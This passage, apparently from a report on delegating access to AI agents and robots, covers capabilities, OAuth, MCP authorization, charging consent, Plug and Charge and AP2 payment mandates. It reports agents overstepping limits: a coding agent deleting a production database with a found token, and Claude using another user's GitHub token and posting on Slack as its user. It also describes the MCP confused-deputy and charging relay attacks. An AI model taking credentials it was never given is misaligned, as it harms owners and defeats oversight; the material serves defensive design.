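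Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the root key, and anyone with that key could also forge tokens. A shop or an auditor therefore cannot verify a macaroon independently, although either could verify a mandate with an ordinary public-key signature. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over older public-key systems are efficiency and ease of adoption, though Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them. Providers can also enforce only the conditions they can test, so limits on purpose remain as hard to enforce as in any other grant.

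### Taking permission back

With an access list, the courier company can withdraw robot 17's permission by deleting a line. Capabilities seem harder to withdraw, because the robot may have copied them or passed them on, and nobody has a list of the current holders. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this the "irrevocability myth" and answer it by putting an intermediary between the holder and the resource.

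The company keeps the real capability to the server and creates a small forwarding program. It gives robot 17 a capability to this program, which passes each request on to the server. To withdraw permission, the company switches the program off. The robot's capability and every copy of it then stop working, because they all go through that program. The program is a simple gateway, a component outside the agent through which every use of a protected resource must pass.

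The company can give each robot its own gateway, so it can cut off one without affecting the rest. But a gateway has to be running whenever a robot needs the server, and it adds delay. Birgisson and colleagues list these drawbacks as reasons to let holders narrow tokens themselves. Their alternatives for withdrawing permission include very short lifetimes, lists of cancelled tokens, and the fresh proofs described above. If each proof lasts one minute, the token will be useless a minute after the company stops issuing them. KeyKOS treated reply keys as a special case. When one program called another, the system created a key for the reply, and every copy of that key became empty as soon as anyone used one.

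An owner can more easily revoke an AI agent's access to a cryptocurrency wallet if the agent doesn't hold the private key. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which an agent may either control a wallet's private keys directly or have delegated authority to sign. A simple wallet accepts any transaction signed with its private key, so if the agent has a copy, the owner usually has to move the money to a new wallet. If a separate signing service holds the key, the owner can tell that service to refuse the agent's next request. Neither arrangement reverses a payment that has already gone through.

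### What OAuth limits

Most online services use OAuth, a framework that lets people give an application limited access to their account without sharing their password. An authorization server obtains the account holder's approval and issues an access token, which the application presents to the service. In OAuth, a "scope" is a short label such as "files:read", which covers much less than the scope of a grant as defined earlier.

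Three additions to OAuth make tokens more specific. Resource indicators (RFC 8707) name the service that should accept a token. Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program swap one token for another, for example before calling a second service. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) replace short labels with structured details of what the application wants to do.

| Mechanism | What it limits | Example for robot 17 | What it leaves open |
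|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope | Kind of action | May start servers | How many, and at what price |
| Resource indicator | Service that accepts the token | The provider's server service, not its storage service | What the robot does at that service |
| Token exchange | What the next program receives | A weaker token for the planning program | Whether the new token really is weaker, which depends on the authorization server's policy |
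| Rich Authorization Request | Details of the action | One server, in the EU, for at most €2 | Total spending, unless someone keeps count |

Rich Authorization Requests come closest to the written grant for robot 17. One example in the standard is a request for permission to make one payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. Token exchange helps trace what happened, because the new token can identify both the person who gave permission and the program acting for them.

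An OAuth token is often less precise than a capability, since a program with a "files:write" token still sends the name of the file separately. Within the account the token covers, the program can be tricked into writing to the wrong file, much like Hardy's compiler.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many AI agents now meet OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of its development kits at more than 400 million a month. In the protocol's vocabulary, an MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the software that connects an agent to it. The rules released on July 28, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), work as follows when a server requires authorization:

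1. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it. The refusal should list the OAuth scopes that the request needs.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, asking for those scopes and naming the MCP server as the only place where it will use the token.
3. The user approves, and the client receives a token.
4. The client repeats its request with the token. The server must check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it, and reject it otherwise.
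5. If a later action needs more permission, the server refuses again and lists what is missing. A client acting for a user should then ask for a new token.

The new token should cover everything the client has already asked for plus the missing scopes, so that the client keeps the permissions it needs elsewhere. This is the reverse of attenuation, since each new token grants more than the last. An agent that reads files, then edits one and later deletes one may end up with a token for all three, although no single task needed them together. The user may have to approve each step, but probably sees each request separately.

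Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers also must not pass a client's token on to another service. A server that needs access to another service must get a separate token for it. MCP's *Security Best Practices* explains that passing tokens along can bypass rate limits and can make the second service's logs show requests as coming from the wrong party.

The same guidance describes a modern confused deputy. Some MCP servers act as a go-between for another company's service and use one fixed identity there for all their clients. When a user first approves the go-between, the other company may store a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval. An attacker can then register their own client with the go-between and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the other company finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker gains access in the user's name. As at Tymshare,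 a permission for one purpose covers a request made for another. The go-between can prevent this by asking for the user's consent separately for each client.

These rules leave gaps for an agent that acquires resources. Authorization is optional in MCP. The core rules build on standards that include resource indicators but not token exchange or Rich Authorization Requests, so they have no standard field for an amount of money. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate directly with the client are not supposed to follow these rules. They take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings already present on the machine, which is convenient but keeps the credentials within reach of programs on the same computer.

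### Agents that use keys they find

In April 2026 an AI coding agent used a token that nobody had given it to delete a company's production database, hosted by the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which does not name the customer. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page identifies the customer as PocketOS.

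While trying to fix an unrelated problem, an agent concluded that deleting a storage volume was reasonable. It found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion command directly to Railway's API. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it. Railway admits that its token creation process did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the data.

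In the terms used earlier, the deletion was outside the principal's grant but not outside what the resource owner's system would accept. Different designs would have had very different effects:

| Design | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| Token limited to another project or a test environment | Railway refuses |
| Token that cannot delete anything | Railway refuses |
| Token that lasts one hour | Railway refuses, if the hour is over |
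| Resource indicator naming Railway | None, since the agent used the token at the right service |
| Broad token kept in a gateway, with no copy on the disk | The agent finds no token, and the gateway can refuse to delete |
| 48-hour delay | The deletion is accepted, but the customer can undo it |

Railway chose the delay and now applies it to all deletions, including those of backups. The delay would have greatly reduced the harm, but it doesn't stop an agent from using a token it has found. Railway also recommends its own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" there. That may be true of requests that go through the server, but in this case the agent could still have bypassed the server if the old token had stayed on the disk.

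A full capability system would have contained the agent earlier. The agent would have started with capabilities for only the files and test environment its task required, so it could not have searched the rest of the disk. Even if it had found the production database's name, knowing the name would not have given it permission to access the database.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports two similar cases that occurred while its staff were trying out versions of the model. In one, an employee asked Claude to submit a code change on GitHub but had not logged it in. Claude searched an internal system, found a misplaced GitHub token that it had identified as another user's, and used it. In the other, Claude needed a tool for searching the company's internal knowledge base. It found a Slack token on the machine where it was running and used it to post a question to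 a Slack bot in a public channel from its user's account.

A narrower token might not have helped in the GitHub case, because such tokens ordinarily allow submitting a code change. The problem was that the token belonged to someone else. A token that works only with a second secret kept by its owner would have helped, as would storing tokens where Claude couldn't search. The Slack case is less clear-cut, since the user had deliberately given Claude broad permissions on the machine. Claude may have had permission to read the token but not to speak publicly as the user.

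Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. It had another model review about 10% of Claude's actions during internal coding work, and the review found "occasional incidents", including more cases of Claude aggressively acquiring tokens. In *Instrumental Choices*, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 took none of the forbidden shortcuts in 168 runs. Anthropic's staff may have used versions that differed from the released model, but short tests with written rules may also miss what an agent does on a real machine with keys within reach. Instructions may not be enough to prevent this behavior. In Anthropic's tests of impossible tasks on a graphical desktop, Claude frequently used unapproved workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them. These were mostly things like inventing a missing email, and Claude was slightly less likely than its predecessor to do something flagrant, such as taking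 a credential to get past a login page.

### Theft, leaks and broad keys

Critics of capabilities point out that anyone who steals one can use it. Theft was hard inside KeyKOS because programs never had access to the bits of a key. On the internet, a thief can copy a capability like any other access key. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests with stolen tokens "appear legitimate to resource servers" and recommends short lifetimes to limit the damage.

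A stronger remedy is to tie the token to a private key that never leaves its holder, as electric cars do when they identify themselves to a charging post with a certificate. A thief who copies the token then lacks the key. But this does little against an agent that can use both on the same machine, which is where agents tend to find tokens. Identity-based systems are also vulnerable to theft, and a stolen login for robot 17 gives the thief everything that any access list allows robot 17, rather than the one resource that a stolen capability would give.

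The objection that keys can leak is harder to answer. In KeyKOS, a program that held a key was allowed to pass it on, whereas robot 17's grant forbids copying its access key. Miller and colleagues argue that such a ban achieves less than it seems to. Even if robot 17 can't give its key to another company's agent, it can carry out that agent's requests and send back the results. The effective way to prevent this is to control whom the robot can communicate with. KeyKOS did this by requiring a program to hold a key to another program before sending it anything. This answer is weak for an agent with open internet access, which can contact almost anyone.

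The owner can at least trace a leaked key to its original recipient. A KeyKOS program could put a number from 0 to 255 in each key it handed out and read the number back whenever someone used the key. If the courier company's gateway gives robots 12 and 17 differently numbered keys and another company's agent uses one with robot 17's number, then robot 17 or someone it passed the key to leaked it.

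The most practical objection is that existing services are built for broad keys. Birgisson and colleagues found in 2014 that cloud services relied almost exclusively on tokens that give unconditional access to whoever has them. Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, and warned that some systems that added them to older mechanisms had "suffered more from the combined disadvantages". He also reported that his capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones and ran well, though he worked for Key Logic, the company that sold KeyKOS.

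Few companies will replace their operating systems or persuade their cloud provider to do so. The courier company can instead put each broad key in a gateway and give its robots narrow credentials that work only there, which requires no changes from the provider. The gateway becomes an attractive target because it holds all the company's broad keys. The gateway also works only if no other copies of those keys exist, so the company has to search its laptops, shared folders and old configuration files for keys and cancel the ones it finds.

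## Charging access for robots, drones and vehicles

Charging systems differ mainly in how they establish the resource owner's consent. A private dock serves machines that belong to the dock's owner. A contract charger switches on only after verifying that a customer has agreed to pay. Some robots and drones need neither and can draw power from any source they can physically reach. An ordinary wall outlet supplies power to anything with the right plug, and the courier company can't put a gateway in front of every outlet in the city.

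| | Private dock | Contract charger | Any reachable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the machine finds power | A beacon or a known position | A list or map of stations | It senses the outlet or the power line |
| How the owner consents | The same person owns the robot and the dock | Through a contract that the charger checks | Nothing in the design establishes consent |
| What stops the charging | A full battery or a preset level | The same, or the station | A full battery or a tripped circuit breaker |
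| Main weakness | It is no help away from home | A valid contract may pay for the wrong vehicle | The machine can take power that nobody offered |

### Docks behind the owner's door

Sweepr360 is building a cleaning robot called Alpha, which uses a dock of the simplest kind. *How a robot finds its way home* (Bryce, 2026) describes how Alpha reaches it. An infrared light on the dock is always on, and Alpha turns toward whichever of its two receivers detects the light. It stops when its contacts touch two metal plates and it senses a voltage. In its first week of docking attempts, in November 2026, Alpha succeeded 53 times out of 80 from about 60 centimeters away.

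The dock does not identify the robot during this procedure. This hardly matters inside a locked building, where the door already limits who can reach the dock. A garage door similarly limits access to the home charging arm in The Next Web's *Xiaomi built a robotic arm that plugs in your EV at home*. The arm locates the parked car, connects the cable and withdraws it when the battery is full or reaches a preset level. The preset level limits how much the car charges, but the owner relies on the garage to keep other people's cars out.

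The arrangement fails once two companies share a building. If a second company's robot has matching contacts and follows infrared light, it can find Alpha's dock as easily as Alpha can.

### Robots that look for outlets

Engineers have been building robots that plug themselves into wall outlets since 1960, when the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory had a machine called the Beast. According to the robotics site Hizook, the Beast wandered white hallways until its batteries ran low, then used photocells to look for black outlets and plugged itself in by feel. In June 2009, Willow Garage's PR2 robot used cameras to plug itself into nine different office outlets.

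Intel's Marvin, also from 2009, found outlets without a camera. Live wiring gives off a weak electric field that alternates 60 times a second in the United States. Marvin's arm held a specially printed plug whose electrodes measured this field and guided the plug to the outlet. Mayton, LeGrand and Smith (2010), in *Robot, feed thyself*, report that the method was faster and more accurate than earlier vision-based methods. It worked on "standard, unmodified electrical outlets".

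This was the main attraction for a robotics laboratory, since a robot that needs no special equipment can charge in any building. It also removed a step at which an owner might have consented. Some earlier methods of finding a position from power lines required an extra signal in the wiring, and a building owner who installed a transmitter for robots would have given at least some consent. The field that Marvin followed surrounds every live outlet, including the one behind the bakery that robot 17 has no permission to use.

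Marvin needed a specially made plug, but plugging things in is now a test task for general-purpose robots. *RoboDojo* (2026), a set of standard tests for robots that handle objects, includes the instruction "Plug the charger into the power strip." In *HexaShell* (2026), an AI coding agent controlling robot arms passed this kind of task in 9 of 30 attempts. With 61 lines of written advice, such as how high to hold the charger and when to let go, it passed 28 of 30. These results measure only dexterity, since the charger was an object on a table and the robot was not charging itself. But poor dexterity used to keep most robots from using other people's outlets, and here a short text file made up for much of it.

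A robot may not need an outlet to get power. *Tiny robot harvests battery power via skin on its feet* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a gel membrane that lets a crawling microrobot generate electricity from the metal surface under it. The owner of a metal pipe probably would not think of the pipe as a power supply, and could not prevent this use by locking a socket.

### Drones that land on power lines

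A team at the University of Southern Denmark built a drone that recharges from overhead power lines. Hoang, Nyboe and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Overhead Powerline Recharging for Uninterrupted Drone Operations*, describe how it works:

1. A radar and a camera locate the cables, and the drone flies up against one from below.
2. The cable pushes a ribbon that closes a two-part magnetic core around it.
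3. The alternating current in the cable creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which drives a current in a coil on the drone.
4. A control circuit uses this current to charge the battery, and the magnetism in the core keeps the drone attached.
5. When the battery is charged, the circuit releases the core and the drone flies off.

The drone weighed 4.3 kilograms and drew about 50 watts from a line carrying roughly 300 amps. In the longest test, it completed five cycles of flying and charging in just over two hours. The software can start and stop charging automatically when the battery voltage crosses set thresholds, but in the test a person used a button to start and stop it. To fit in more cycles, the team used and replaced only about 20% of the battery's charge per cycle.

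More current in the line makes charging faster. The team put the time to restore 55% of the battery at 5.8 hours on a 100-amp line and calculated 28 minutes for a 1,000-amp line. Both are much longer than the drone's flight time of 7.5 minutes.

The team had the use of the test line, at an airport in Odense, so consent was not an issue. The drone's software would not check for consent on other lines either. The control circuit chooses what to do from three inputs, none of which indicates who owns the line: a command to open or close, the current in the line and the state of the battery. The test was subject to a legal limit on when the drone could fly, because of crewed aircraft nearby, but that rule concerned airspace and not electricity.

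Such drones have since been used outside the test site. *Energy companies deploy drones that can recharge by straddling power lines* (Tyson, 2026) describes NOMAD drones, which land on live high-voltage lines, charge and move on without returning to a base. Each can monitor 25 kilometers of grid. *Nomadic raises $6 million to deploy autonomous drones* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they weigh 4 kilograms and have operated for 20,000 hours on European and US grids, on lines of up to 420 kilovolts.

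An energy company that uses such a drone on its own lines can treat them all as private charging docks. But the drone can charge just as well from the next line, which may belong to someone else. The other owner would be unlikely to notice, because a three-phase line at 420 kilovolts and 300 amps carries about 218 megawatts, more than four million times what the Danish drone took. The grant therefore has to limit where the drone may charge, for example with a map of permitted lines that it checks before it lands.

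### Plug and Charge, message by message

Contract charging is furthest developed for electric cars. ISO 15118, the leading European standard for communication between cars and fast chargers, includes Plug and Charge, which lets a driver charge by plugging in, without using a card or an app. *Charge It to My Neighbor* (Löw, Hutzelmann and colleagues, 2025) and *Streamlining Plug-and-Charge Authorization for Electric Vehicles with OAuth2 and OIDC* (Primbs, Kern and colleagues, 2025) both describe the steps.

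Suppose the courier company has an electric van and a contract with a charging provider. The van stops at a station that belongs to a separate operator.

1. The station sends a certificate containing its identifier, and the two set up an encrypted connection. In the newer version of the standard, the van must present a certificate of its own as well.
2. The station lists the ways to pay, and the van chooses payment by contract.
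3. The van sends its contract certificate, in which the charging provider vouches that a certain public key belongs to a customer with a contract.
4. The station replies with a random challenge of 16 bytes.
5. The van signs the challenge with the private key that matches its certificate, and returns the signature.
6. The station checks the signature and confirms that a provider it recognizes issued the certificate. If both checks succeed, it authorizes the charge.
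7. While charging, the van may also sign the station's meter readings, which the operator can use as proof of what it delivered.
8. The operator bills the provider, and the provider bills the courier company.

The van's contract carries the courier company's permission, and the operator's consent comes from its arrangement with the provider.

However, the contract's scope is crude. Primbs and colleagues call the authorization "binary" because a contract either allows a vehicle to charge or does not. None of the eight steps sets a daily limit or restricts the van to certain stations. Plug and Charge is also still uncommon. According to Löw and colleagues, most drivers who use these stations pay separately, for instance by credit card.

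### A signature that names no station

Because the random challenge changes each time, a thief cannot record one of the van's signatures and use it again the next day. However, a thief can still forward a new challenge to the van and get a signature on the spot. Löw and colleagues showed that this could make one vehicle pay for another's electricity.

In their scenario, the thief parks at a real station and connects a fake one to the courier company's van, which may be on the other side of town. The thief's car presents the van's contract certificate as its own. The real station sends a challenge, the thief's equipment passes it to the van, and the van signs it because the request looks like any other. The equipment relays the signature to the real station, which accepts it, even though the thief never learns the van's private key. The thief's car then charges, and the courier company gets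 the bill.

The attack works because the van signs only the random bytes. Its signature proves that the van has a contract and has seen this challenge, but doesn't include the van's location. Hardy's compiler had the opposite problem, since its request specified the file but not the permission.

Besides a cable and a radio link, a thief would need a certificate extracted from a real station, because the van accepts a station only if it presents a genuine one. The van cannot verify that the certificate belongs to the station it is plugged into, so the thief could use one stolen from a single badly protected station to impersonate any other, even in another country. Under the newer version of the standard, the thief would also need a stolen vehicle certificate.

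Löw and colleagues carried out the attack with their own charging station, a simulated vehicle and two modems. They did not try it on a production car. Before publishing, they informed CharIN, the organization that manages the charging system, and several large manufacturers of stations. The manufacturers acknowledged the report but saw no need for immediate action.

The direct remedy is for the van to sign the station's identifier along with the challenge. Suppose the fake station uses a certificate stolen from station 51, while the thief's car stands at station 88. The van would sign the challenge together with "51". Station 88 would check the signature against the challenge and "88", find a mismatch and refuse to charge the car. The thief could not produce a valid signature for "88" without the van's private key.

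This would greatly narrow the attack, because a certificate stolen from one weak station would no longer work at the others. A thief who had stolen station 88's own certificate could still charge there, because the numbers would match.

Löw and colleagues also propose a version that leaves the message format unchanged. The station would use 5 of the 16 challenge bytes for a code that identifies its country and operator. The van would compare this code with the certificate it had received, and stop if they differed. This ties the challenge to an operator but not to a particular station, so a certificate stolen from one station could still be used at the operator's other stations. Updated vans would also have to refuse Plug and Charge at every station with the old software, because otherwise a thief could go to one of those.

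Other remedies address the stolen certificate. Vehicles could be required to check whether a station's certificate has been cancelled, which the standard leaves optional. Certificates could also include the station's coordinates for the vehicle to compare with its own position. Measuring delays to detect the forwarding would be less reliable, since response times vary a great deal between vehicles, stations and cables.

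### Adding limits to a charging contract

The contract would have no cost limit even if the signature were perfectly bound. Primbs and colleagues propose adding a limit when the vehicle first receives its contract certificate, using OAuth with Rich Authorization Requests.

The driver connects a phone to the car by scanning a code on the car's screen, chooses a provider and sets the limits. The car sends the limits to the provider's authorization server. The driver then logs in on the phone, checks that the phone and car show the same short code, and reviews and approves the limits. The car receives a token, which it exchanges for a contract certificate.

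Primbs and colleagues suggest three limits, each with a particular misuse in mind:

| Limit | Misuse it addresses |
|---|---|
| Start and end of the permission | Someone charges a rental car on the contract after the rental has ended |
| Highest total cost in that period | A car thief goes on charging indefinitely |
| Highest cost per day | Someone uses a small car's stolen certificate to charge a truck |

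The proposal also has the car generate its own private key inside a secure chip, and the key never leaves the chip. At present the provider generates the key and sends it to the car in encrypted form, so a leak at the provider could expose the keys of many customers.

The researchers tested the process 50 times, with a small Raspberry Pi computer in place of the car. A program for analyzing security protocols found no way to break the authentication between car and provider, assuming that the driver's phone and the scanned code were secure.

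Everything after the installation works as before, so the relay weakness remains. The thief does not need the private key, because a secure chip would sign the forwarded challenge like any other. A daily limit would reduce the loss if someone enforced it. The certificate contains the validity period, so any station can check it. The proposal allows the other limits to be stored as custom attributes, but a station can't apply an attribute it doesn't recognize. As with copied tokens, the provider would also have to keep a running total, in this case across all stations.

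A daily cost limit would suit robot 17, whose grant allows €3 a day for charging. The approval process would suit the robot less well, because it is designed for a vehicle with a screen and a person beside it. An alternative from Löw and colleagues may be more practical. The vehicle reads the station's identifier and sends it to the manufacturer's server, which asks the operator to start the charge remotely, as phone apps already do.

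If the courier company ran this server itself, the server could act as a gateway. Robot 17 would hold no payment credential, and the server could check the day's total and the list of permitted charging firms before each request. But a robot without an internet connection could not charge.

### Five cents of electricity

Neither a contract nor a gateway prevents robot 17 from using the bakery's outlet, so only the law protects the bakery. In 2013 a man near Atlanta, Georgia, plugged his Nissan Leaf into an outdoor outlet at a middle school while he played tennis. A police officer arrived after about 20 minutes. According to Green Car Reports, the man admitted that he had no permission, and the police later arrested him for theft. He spent 15 hours in jail. The police chief put the value of the electricity at about 5 cents, which is plausible because a typical electric car draws 12 amps from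 a 120-volt outlet, or about half a kilowatt-hour in 20 minutes.

The case does little to show where the law draws the line. The police cited the "totality of the circumstances", and the school had previously told the man that he wasn't allowed on the tennis courts. Green Car Reports later reported that the charge would be dropped. A year earlier, a judge in Illinois was accused of misusing public funds by charging his car at the courthouse. Although his electricity was worth far more than the Georgia man's, he was cleared after explaining that the sheriff had let him install the outlet. He agreed to pay for the power, at 87 cents for a full charge.

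Some countries needed a separate offense for taking electricity because it is not an object that a thief can carry away. Germany created one in 1900, after its highest court had ruled that electricity was not a "thing" under theft law. In England and Wales, section 13 of the Theft Act 1968 makes it a crime to use electricity dishonestly and "without due authority", and sets no minimum amount.

A robot cannot be dishonest in the legal sense, so a prosecutor would have to consider the people responsible for it. If the courier company's engineers had programmed its robots to use any outlet they found, the engineers' intent would be fairly easy to show. If a robot had started doing this without being programmed to, a criminal case would probably be much harder to make, although the bakery could still ask the company to reimburse it.

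Small amounts of power can add up to a substantial sum across a fleet. If 200 robots each take 5 cents' worth three times a day, the company saves €30 a day, or €10,950 a year. Spread evenly over 600 buildings, this costs each owner €18.25 a year, a loss that few would notice and fewer would sue over.

The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, requires courts to dismiss cases too trivial to deserve a conviction, but it also allows prosecutors to add up thefts that belong to one scheme, even if they have several victims. Unpaid charging by a fleet running the same software looks much more like one scheme than like 600 unrelated lapses. The principal should therefore apply its limit on unpaid power to the fleet's combined total.

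Cost is also a poor measure of the risk to the building. The US electrical code generally limits a continuous load to 80% of a circuit's rating, which is 12 amps on a 15-amp circuit, or 1,440 watts at 120 volts. Two robots charging at 500 watts each stay below this limit, but adding a third would exceed it. Green Car Reports points out that someone standing at an outlet cannot know what else is on the circuit or whether the wiring is sound. In rare cases, plugging in could start a fire.

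### Out of power in a hospital corridor

Suppose robot 17 is delivering a parcel to a hospital ward when a broken elevator forces it into a long detour. It stops next to an outlet in a corridor that staff use for moving beds. Plugging in would exceed the robot's grant, which covers only the depot and two named charging firms, and would draw power that the hospital has never agreed to supply to visiting robots.

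The robot can refuse to charge. This respects the hospital's rights over its electricity but may leave the robot blocking a corridor, so it should stop while it still has enough power to move to the wall and call for help. In the office tests described earlier, agents took far fewer forbidden shortcuts when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A call also lets the hospital consent, which it does if an authorized employee plugs the robot in. The courier company can give its own approval remotely.

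A reserved energy margin makes the situation less likely. Before each trip, the robot checks that

*E* ≥ *E*(trip) + *E*(charger) + *m*

where *E* is the energy in its battery, *E*(trip) is what the delivery needs, *E*(charger) is what it takes to get from there to a permitted charger, and *m* is the margin. If the robot uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours per kilometer, the delivery is 2 kilometers away, the charger is 1 kilometer beyond it and the margin is 0.2 kilowatt-hours, the robot needs at least 0.5 kilowatt-hours to set out.

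The margin should be an amount of energy, not a percentage. O'Shei (2026), in *Frequent dwell charging cuts robot battery weight*, summarizes an interview with Ben Waters, the head of the charging company WiBotic. Letting robots run down to 20% before they cross a building to recharge works for five robots but causes gridlock with forty. The alternative is to top them up during short pauses and keep them between 40 and 80%. One advantage is that the robots can carry smaller batteries, so the higher percentage can leave less energy in reserve. A 0.8-kilowatt-hour battery at 40% holds 0.32 kilowatt-hours, while a 2-kilowatt-hour battery at 20% holds 0.4.

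A drone may need a much larger margin. Hoang and colleagues' drone could hardly lift off once its battery fell below 45%, so nearly half its charge was useless for reaching another power source.

No reasonable margin covers every broken elevator. For the remaining cases, the hospital and the courier company could agree in advance on an emergency permission. Hospitals already use something similar for patient records, often called "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open a file that is normally off limits and records the access for later review. For robot 17, the scope might look like this:

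| Scope field | Emergency permission |
|---|---|
| Amount | 0.05 kWh, enough for about 500 meters |
| Rate | 200 watts |
| Purpose | Clearing a passage or completing an urgent medical delivery |
| Counterparty | The hospital |
| Time | Once, then blocked until a person has reviewed the case |
| Place | Outlets that the hospital has marked for this use |
| Passing on | No |

This electricity would cost 2.5 cents at the price robot 17 paid at the supermarket. The choice of outlets matters more than the amount, since some hospital circuits supply medical equipment. When the robot plugs in, it should notify both organizations and record its position, its battery level and its reason for charging.

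A low battery should not count as an emergency by itself, because any robot could run its battery down by skipping a paid charge, and the courier company would then get free electricity. The reviewer should check whether the robot had enough energy when it set out, as well as what happened in the corridor. If robots need the emergency permission every week, their energy margin is too small.

The hospital must agree to emergency charging in advance. A doctor who overrides the rules on patient records follows a procedure the hospital set up, but the courier company has no authority over the hospital's electricity. If the company wrote its own emergency permission, the log would only record a violation. Without an agreement, the robot should refuse to charge and call for help.

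A hospital that charged robots from several companies would also need a common way to recognize them. ISO 15118 provides one for road vehicles, with contracts, certificates and billing between companies. For driverless vehicles in factories and warehouses, VDA 5050, an interface published by German industry associations, includes commands to start and stop charging. It connects vehicles to their control system, so it does not cover whether an outside company's robot may use a dock or who pays. A hospital could get by with an outlet that stays off until the hospital's server switches it on for a named robot and a set amount, at the request of a courier company's server.

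## Payment protocols and signed mandates

The van's charging contract covers only electricity from a limited set of stations. An agent that shops for a person may need to buy almost anything from almost any seller. It usually has to pay by card, and card payment is designed for a person at the checkout.

When someone buys a coat online, the seller's website collects the card number, expiry date and security code and passes them to the bank that issued the card. The bank sees the amount and the seller, estimates the risk of fraud and sometimes asks the cardholder to confirm in an app. It usually doesn't learn which coat the customer wanted, and it has little need to, because the customer's click after seeing the coat and the total counts as consent.

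A user may on Monday authorize an agent to buy something, and the agent may buy it on Friday from a shop the user has never visited. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, writes that current payment systems offer little support for delegating authority to software or for proving what a user intended. If the agent just enters the user's card number, the bank cannot tell whether the agent followed the user's instructions. Anyone who steals the number from the agent can spend up to the card's limit until the bank blocks the card.

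EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to find out what the consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### AP2's roles and mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most detailed public attempt to record that authorization. Google announced it in September 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines five roles, several of which one company may fill:

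| Role | Task | What it verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and pays | Nothing that the others rely on |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are about to authorize and obtains a signature | The user's consent, for instance by fingerprint |
| Merchant | Signs the final checkout and delivers the goods | The checkout mandate |
| Credential provider | Holds the payment details and releases a token, as a digital wallet does | The payment mandate |
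| Merchant payment processor | Charges the card or account | That the token belongs to this checkout |

The shopping agent normally runs on a language model, but the trusted surface must not. The other three may use language models to communicate, as long as deterministic code does the verifying. AP2 assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so it treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

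AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. The payment mandate covers what the agent may pay. The credential provider verifies it, as does the card network if one is involved, and the payment processor uses it to check the token.

Each mandate can be open, setting limits the user approves in advance, or closed, authorizing one specific purchase. A user who is present approves closed mandates directly. A user who expects to be away signs open mandates, and the agent later signs closed ones within those limits. This is a form of attenuation, like adding conditions to a macaroon, but the merchant and the credential provider can each check the result.

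Either the user or the company that provides the agent can sign a mandate. The user signs with a digital credential that a bank or another issuer has provided in advance. The company signs on the user's behalf after displaying the limits to the user on its own trusted surface. In that case, merchants have to trust the company to obtain consent every time, and the company has to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach.

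### Two tickets near the stage

One of AP2's examples is a request to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. Suppose Lena makes this request before a long flight. The tickets go on sale on Friday at 10:00, and the seller has already published product codes for blocks A and B, the two nearest the stage.

1. Before the flight, the agent drafts an open checkout mandate for two tickets in block A or B from the official seller. It also drafts an open payment mandate for at most $1,000, payable to that seller from one of Lena's cards. Both contain the agent's public key and expire on Friday night.
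2. The trusted surface, here a screen in Lena's wallet app, shows her the limits. She approves them with a fingerprint, the app signs both mandates, and she boards the plane.
3. On Friday the agent puts two block B tickets in its cart at $475 each. The seller returns a signed description of the checkout, with a total of $950.
4. The agent computes a hash of this document, a short code that would change if anyone altered the document. It puts the same hash in a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, then signs both with its private key.
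5. The credential provider, here the company behind the wallet app, receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, the seller, the card and the amount, and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The seller receives the token and the open and closed checkout mandates. It checks that the hash matches the checkout it signed and that two block B tickets satisfy Lena's limits.
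7. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same checkout, then charges the card.
8. The processor sends a signed payment receipt to the agent, the credential provider and the card network. The seller sends the agent a signed checkout receipt with an order number. Each receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate it answers, so the documents can later serve as evidence.

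If the tickets had cost $520 each, the credential provider would have refused the $1,040 total and returned a signed error. If the seller had instead added a $20 insurance policy, the $970 total would still have been within the limit, but the checkout would have failed the item check because AP2 allows nothing in the cart beyond what the mandate lists.

However, the seller itself performs that check. The credential provider can't do it, because the payment mandate contains the amount, the payee and the hash but no list of items. If the agent had signed for the insurance anyway, a dishonest seller could have taken the $970, although the checkout it signed would be evidence against it in a dispute.

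Keeping the two mandates separate also protects Lena's privacy. Her $1,000 limit appears only in the payment mandate, so the seller need not learn how much she was willing to pay. This protection is weaker if the seller processes its own payments, which AP2 permits.

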